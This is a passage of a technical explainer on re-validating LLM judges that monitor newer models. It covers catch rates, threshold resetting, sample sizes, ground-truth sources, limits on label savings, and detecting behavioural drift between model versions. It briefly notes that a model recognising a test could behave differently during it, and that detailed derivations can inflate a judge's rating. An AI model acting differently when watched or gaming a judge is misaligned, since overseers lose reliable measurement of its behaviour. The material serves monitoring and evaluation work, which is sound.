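An operator can re-validate a judge in four steps.

1. Collect outputs from the new model whose correct verdicts are known from a source other than the judge.
2. Run the judge on them, and calculate its catch rate and false alarm rate for each type of violation and level of difficulty.
3. Reset the threshold so that the judge flags a chosen share of the new model's good outputs, say 1%. Then measure the catch rate again on outputs that played no part in setting the threshold.
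4. Keep the judge, retrain it, send some of its work to a stronger judge, or retire it.

The collection has to include outputs that the judge passed. If people label only flagged outputs, the judge will appear to have caught every bad one. Labeling a random sample of passed outputs can expose a low catch rate. In the example with a 3% flag rate, 1,000 passed outputs would include about 7 bad ones if the catch rate was 0.60 and about 57 if it was 0.17.

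One way to grade a task's difficulty is by how often the new model succeeds on repeated attempts. Separate error rates for each type of violation also matter, because a judge may still catch insults while missing most errors in code. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise lets a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs when it estimates a model's overall performance.

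The operator can keep the judge if resetting the threshold restores the catch rate, which can happen when an update only shifts all the scores. If the catch rate stays low, retraining the judge may help, but only with enough correctly labelled outputs from the new model.

If the judge fails on one type of work, the operator can escalate that type to a stronger judge or a person. That reviewer should check all of it, or at least a random sample, not just the outputs the weak judge flags.

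A judge should be retired if its catch rate is no higher than its false alarm rate, because its flags are then no better than random ones. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates ran from −6 to 25 points, so its verdicts may have been no better than random.

Correcting a judge for a known preference, such as one for long answers, can make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on a dataset with seven ranked answers to each question, where longer answers tended to rank higher. Removing the judge's preference for length reduced the share of the top two answers it found from 58% to 52%. However, GPT-4 supplied the rankings and may also have preferred longer answers.

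### How many known outputs it takes

To estimate a catch rate c to within e, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96²·c(1 − c) / e²

known bad outputs. The number is largest when c is 0.5, so 384 bad outputs are enough to fix any catch rate to within 5 points. Five types of violation would need up to 1,920. With only 50 bad outputs of each type, the margin could be as wide as 14 points.

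Bad outputs can be hard to find. If one output in 1,000 is bad, someone has to examine about 384,000 random outputs to find 384 bad ones. Operators can provoke bad outputs instead, but those may differ from the ones that occur in ordinary use.

A judge that catches every bad output in a test can also still miss some in use. With a true miss rate of 1%, it has about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching all 300 bad outputs in a test. Zero misses in 300 cases therefore don't rule out a miss rate of 1%, and in general, zero misses in n cases don't rule out a rate of about 3/n.

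These figures assume that the outputs are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked models the same questions in several wordings and found that similarity among the replies increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold. At that rate, 384 replies would give only as much information as 128 independent ones.

When bad outputs are rare, the false alarm rate needs even more care than the catch rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected result. If the flag rate comes from a very large sample, the standard error of b is

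√[(1 − b)²·f(1 − f)/n<sub>good</sub> + b²·c(1 − c)/n<sub>bad</sub>] / (c − f),

where n<sub>good</sub> and n<sub>bad</sub> are the numbers of known good and bad outputs. With 1,000 good outputs and 384 bad ones, the estimate of 6.7% has a margin of 5.7 points either way. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the false alarm rate. Raising the number of good outputs to 10,000 cuts the margin to 2.4 points.

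Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten good and ten bad outputs, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs. *Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several models to choose which outputs people should label. Those scores can't reveal mistakes that all the models miss, so it is sensible to label some random outputs as well.

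### Where ground truth can come from

A weak judge cannot supply the ground truth for its own test. Each of the alternatives has a bias.

| Source | What it can miss or get wrong | Likely effect on the measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | Work that has no answer key or automatic test | Too high if flaws in the remaining work are subtler |
| Formal proof checkers | Arguments nobody has formalised, and formal statements that don't match the original question | Too high if informal arguments hide harder mistakes |
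| Later outcomes, such as software failures | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the output | Too high, because the obvious failures come to light first |
| Expert panels | Mistakes the experts cannot recognise | Too high if the judge misses the same mistakes |
| Planted errors | The kinds of mistake the overseen model makes by itself | Too high or too low |

Tasks with checkable answers are easy to label in large numbers. Formal proof checkers provide dependable labels, but answer keys can contain errors. A judge that does well on mathematics may also do badly on legal advice.

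Later outcomes cover the work a company cares about, but they may take months to appear, and they are missing for anything the judge blocked. If a judge stops an agent from deleting a file, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm, so outcomes reveal some of the judge's misses but few of its false alarms.

Experts can assess work that has no answer key, though they may disagree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators initially agreed on only 65% of cases for one of three questions about agents' behaviour. Excluding the labels they settled after disagreeing changed the ranking of the automated evaluators on that question. Expert panels are also hard to reassemble for each new model. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with experts on executive decisions, warns that its results will become harder to extend as the same people become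 unavailable.

Existing tests of judges focus mainly on agreement with ordinary people's preferences, according to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). These preferences are easier to collect, but people may prefer a convincing wrong answer, and a judge that makes the same mistake would get credit for it.

An operator can mix outputs with planted errors into live traffic, as testing programmes do with pre-scored essays, and check whether the judge catches them. This is useful for detecting a sudden failure of the judge, but less suited to estimating what share of a model's errors it catches, because the errors a model makes naturally can be much harder or easier to recognise than planted ones.

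Using another model to label the test cases can make the test circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 collections of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Such labels can be wrong, as when two frontier models approved a flawed leak-detection benchmark.

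### How much labelling a weak judge can save

To reduce labelling, a company might label a few outputs and use them to correct the judge's verdicts on thousands of others. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, proves that this method saves at most half of the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the Matthews correlation. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best correction method they consider makes each label worth at most

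1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. The first part of the proof uses a standard statistical limit, the Cramér–Rao bound, to show that no other unbiased method can do better with labels from a random sample.

The second part shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half. The proof considers every way of dividing the judge's errors between misses and false alarms. ρ² is highest when the judge is exactly as accurate as the model and makes only false alarms. For example, if the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, such a judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so 900 of its verdicts are also right.

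In that case, every answer the judge passes is correct, but a flagged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Before the judge's verdicts, the variance of an answer's score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, only the flagged fifth of the answers is uncertain, with a variance of 0.25 each, so the average variance is 0.05. Each label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 ordinary labels. More generally, if the model and the judge are both right with probability x, each label is worth 2x ordinary labels, which approaches 2 as x approaches 1.

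Real judges can save far fewer labels. If a model is right 90% of the time and a verifier catches 17% of its wrong answers and accepts 95% of its correct ones, each label used with the verifier is worth only 1.02 labels without it. Dorner and colleagues also tested judges on a general knowledge exam and on chatbot replies. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

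The theorem applies to any judge, whatever its size, that is no more accurate than one that approves everything. A judge that approves everything is right exactly as often as the model, so if the model is right 99% of the time, the theorem covers a judge whose verdicts are 98% accurate. A small judge may escape the theorem's limit on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. If it makes half as many errors as the model, for example, the limit on its savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

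*The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, similarly concludes from experiments that a large number of verdicts from its judges could not replace even a modest number of human labels. The judges often accepted bad results.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average performance, so it does not limit how useful a judge can be for blocking individual outputs. But it does mean that when a new model has surpassed the judge, a company cannot use that judge to avoid most of the cost of labelling the model's outputs.

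### Comparing two versions of a model

Detecting that a model has changed can require less of a judge than measuring how good the model is. If the catch rate and false alarm rate are the same for both versions, the difference between their flag rates is

(b<sub>new</sub> − b<sub>old</sub>)·(c − f).

The judge's errors make the difference look smaller, but as long as c is greater than f, they cannot create a difference or reverse it.

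Kaplan uses this idea to detect changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, such as whether they would accept more resources than a task needs, and another model classifies the replies. To test the method, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. The method also includes a null test, which compares two sets of replies from an unchanged model. Across 40 such comparisons on the questions about self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in only two.

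The classifier labelled only 77% of known harmful medical answers as harmful, though it labelled all the correct ones as safe. With its reasoning turned off, one model gave answers that the classifier labelled harmful 8% of the time after training on 25% harmful advice, and 54% after training on entirely harmful advice. If the classifier caught 77% of the harmful answers in both cases, the true rates were about 10% and 70%, so it understated the increase but got its direction right.

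Kaplan argues that a judge used this way does not have to be more capable than the model, because its blind spots cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. The null test cannot show that they are the same, because it compares a model with itself. Suppose a new version is more capable, and the judge's catch rate falls from 60% to 17% while its false alarm rate stays at 2%. If the share of bad outputs rises from 2% to 5%, the flag rate falls from 3.2% to 2.8%, so the comparison suggests a slight improvement even though the model has become much worse.

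The judge's error rates are more likely to stay constant after a small amount of extra training than after a move to a new generation of models. Even then, the method cannot detect a change entirely within the judge's blind spot, and a model that recognises the test could behave differently during it. Detecting small changes also takes many replies: about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.4% rate of harmful replies from a 0.9% rate.

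The test settings also matter. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave almost the same share of acceptable answers about self-interest as one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its share was 30 percentage points lower. A better judge would not have revealed the change when reasoning was on, because the change barely appeared in the answers.

Comparing different models is riskier than comparing two versions of one. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. Two better models get all of those questions right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, so the first scores 85% and the second 95%. The judge agrees with the first model on 95% of questions and with the second on 85%, so it ranks the weaker model higher. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens under these conditions.

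A judge with high accuracy can still rank models incorrectly. In one set of experiments, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate but got the ranking of ten leading models badly wrong, while a simulated judge that was only 60% accurate ranked models almost perfectly. The simulated judge's errors were random, so they affected every model in much the same way.

### Comparing models that all pass

Once several models solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to distinguish such models by showing a judge two correct solutions to the same problem and asking which came from the more capable model. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert the judge's choices into a prediction of how well a new model would do on harder problems.

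Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the study's ability scale. Assuming every new model was as good as the average older one gave an error of 1.37, and having the judge score solutions one at a time gave 1.01. The judges were models from the previous half-year, but their predictions did not get noticeably worse as the new models moved further ahead of the older ones.

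The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of method. Switching between three judges changed the error on a task by a median of 0.30, compared with a median gap of 0.78 between comparing pairs and scoring single solutions. But 0.30 is still larger than the method's average error of 0.26. The three judges were the strongest older models available, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker judge would do as well.

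The method failed when reasoning models appeared. On mathematics in early 2025, its error was 0.24 for ordinary models but 6.20 for the first reasoning models, whose ability it badly underestimated. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. Collecting more comparisons did not reliably help, and in one case made the predictions worse, probably because the judge repeated the same bias.

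In one example, the judge preferred a physics solution with a detailed derivation to a shorter one, but missed a false statement in the derivation. This suggests that the judge was responding to detail, so a model trained to write longer derivations might appear more capable without being so. The method also starts from solutions already known to be correct, so it can help rank models, but an operator cannot use it to check whether a particular answer is right.
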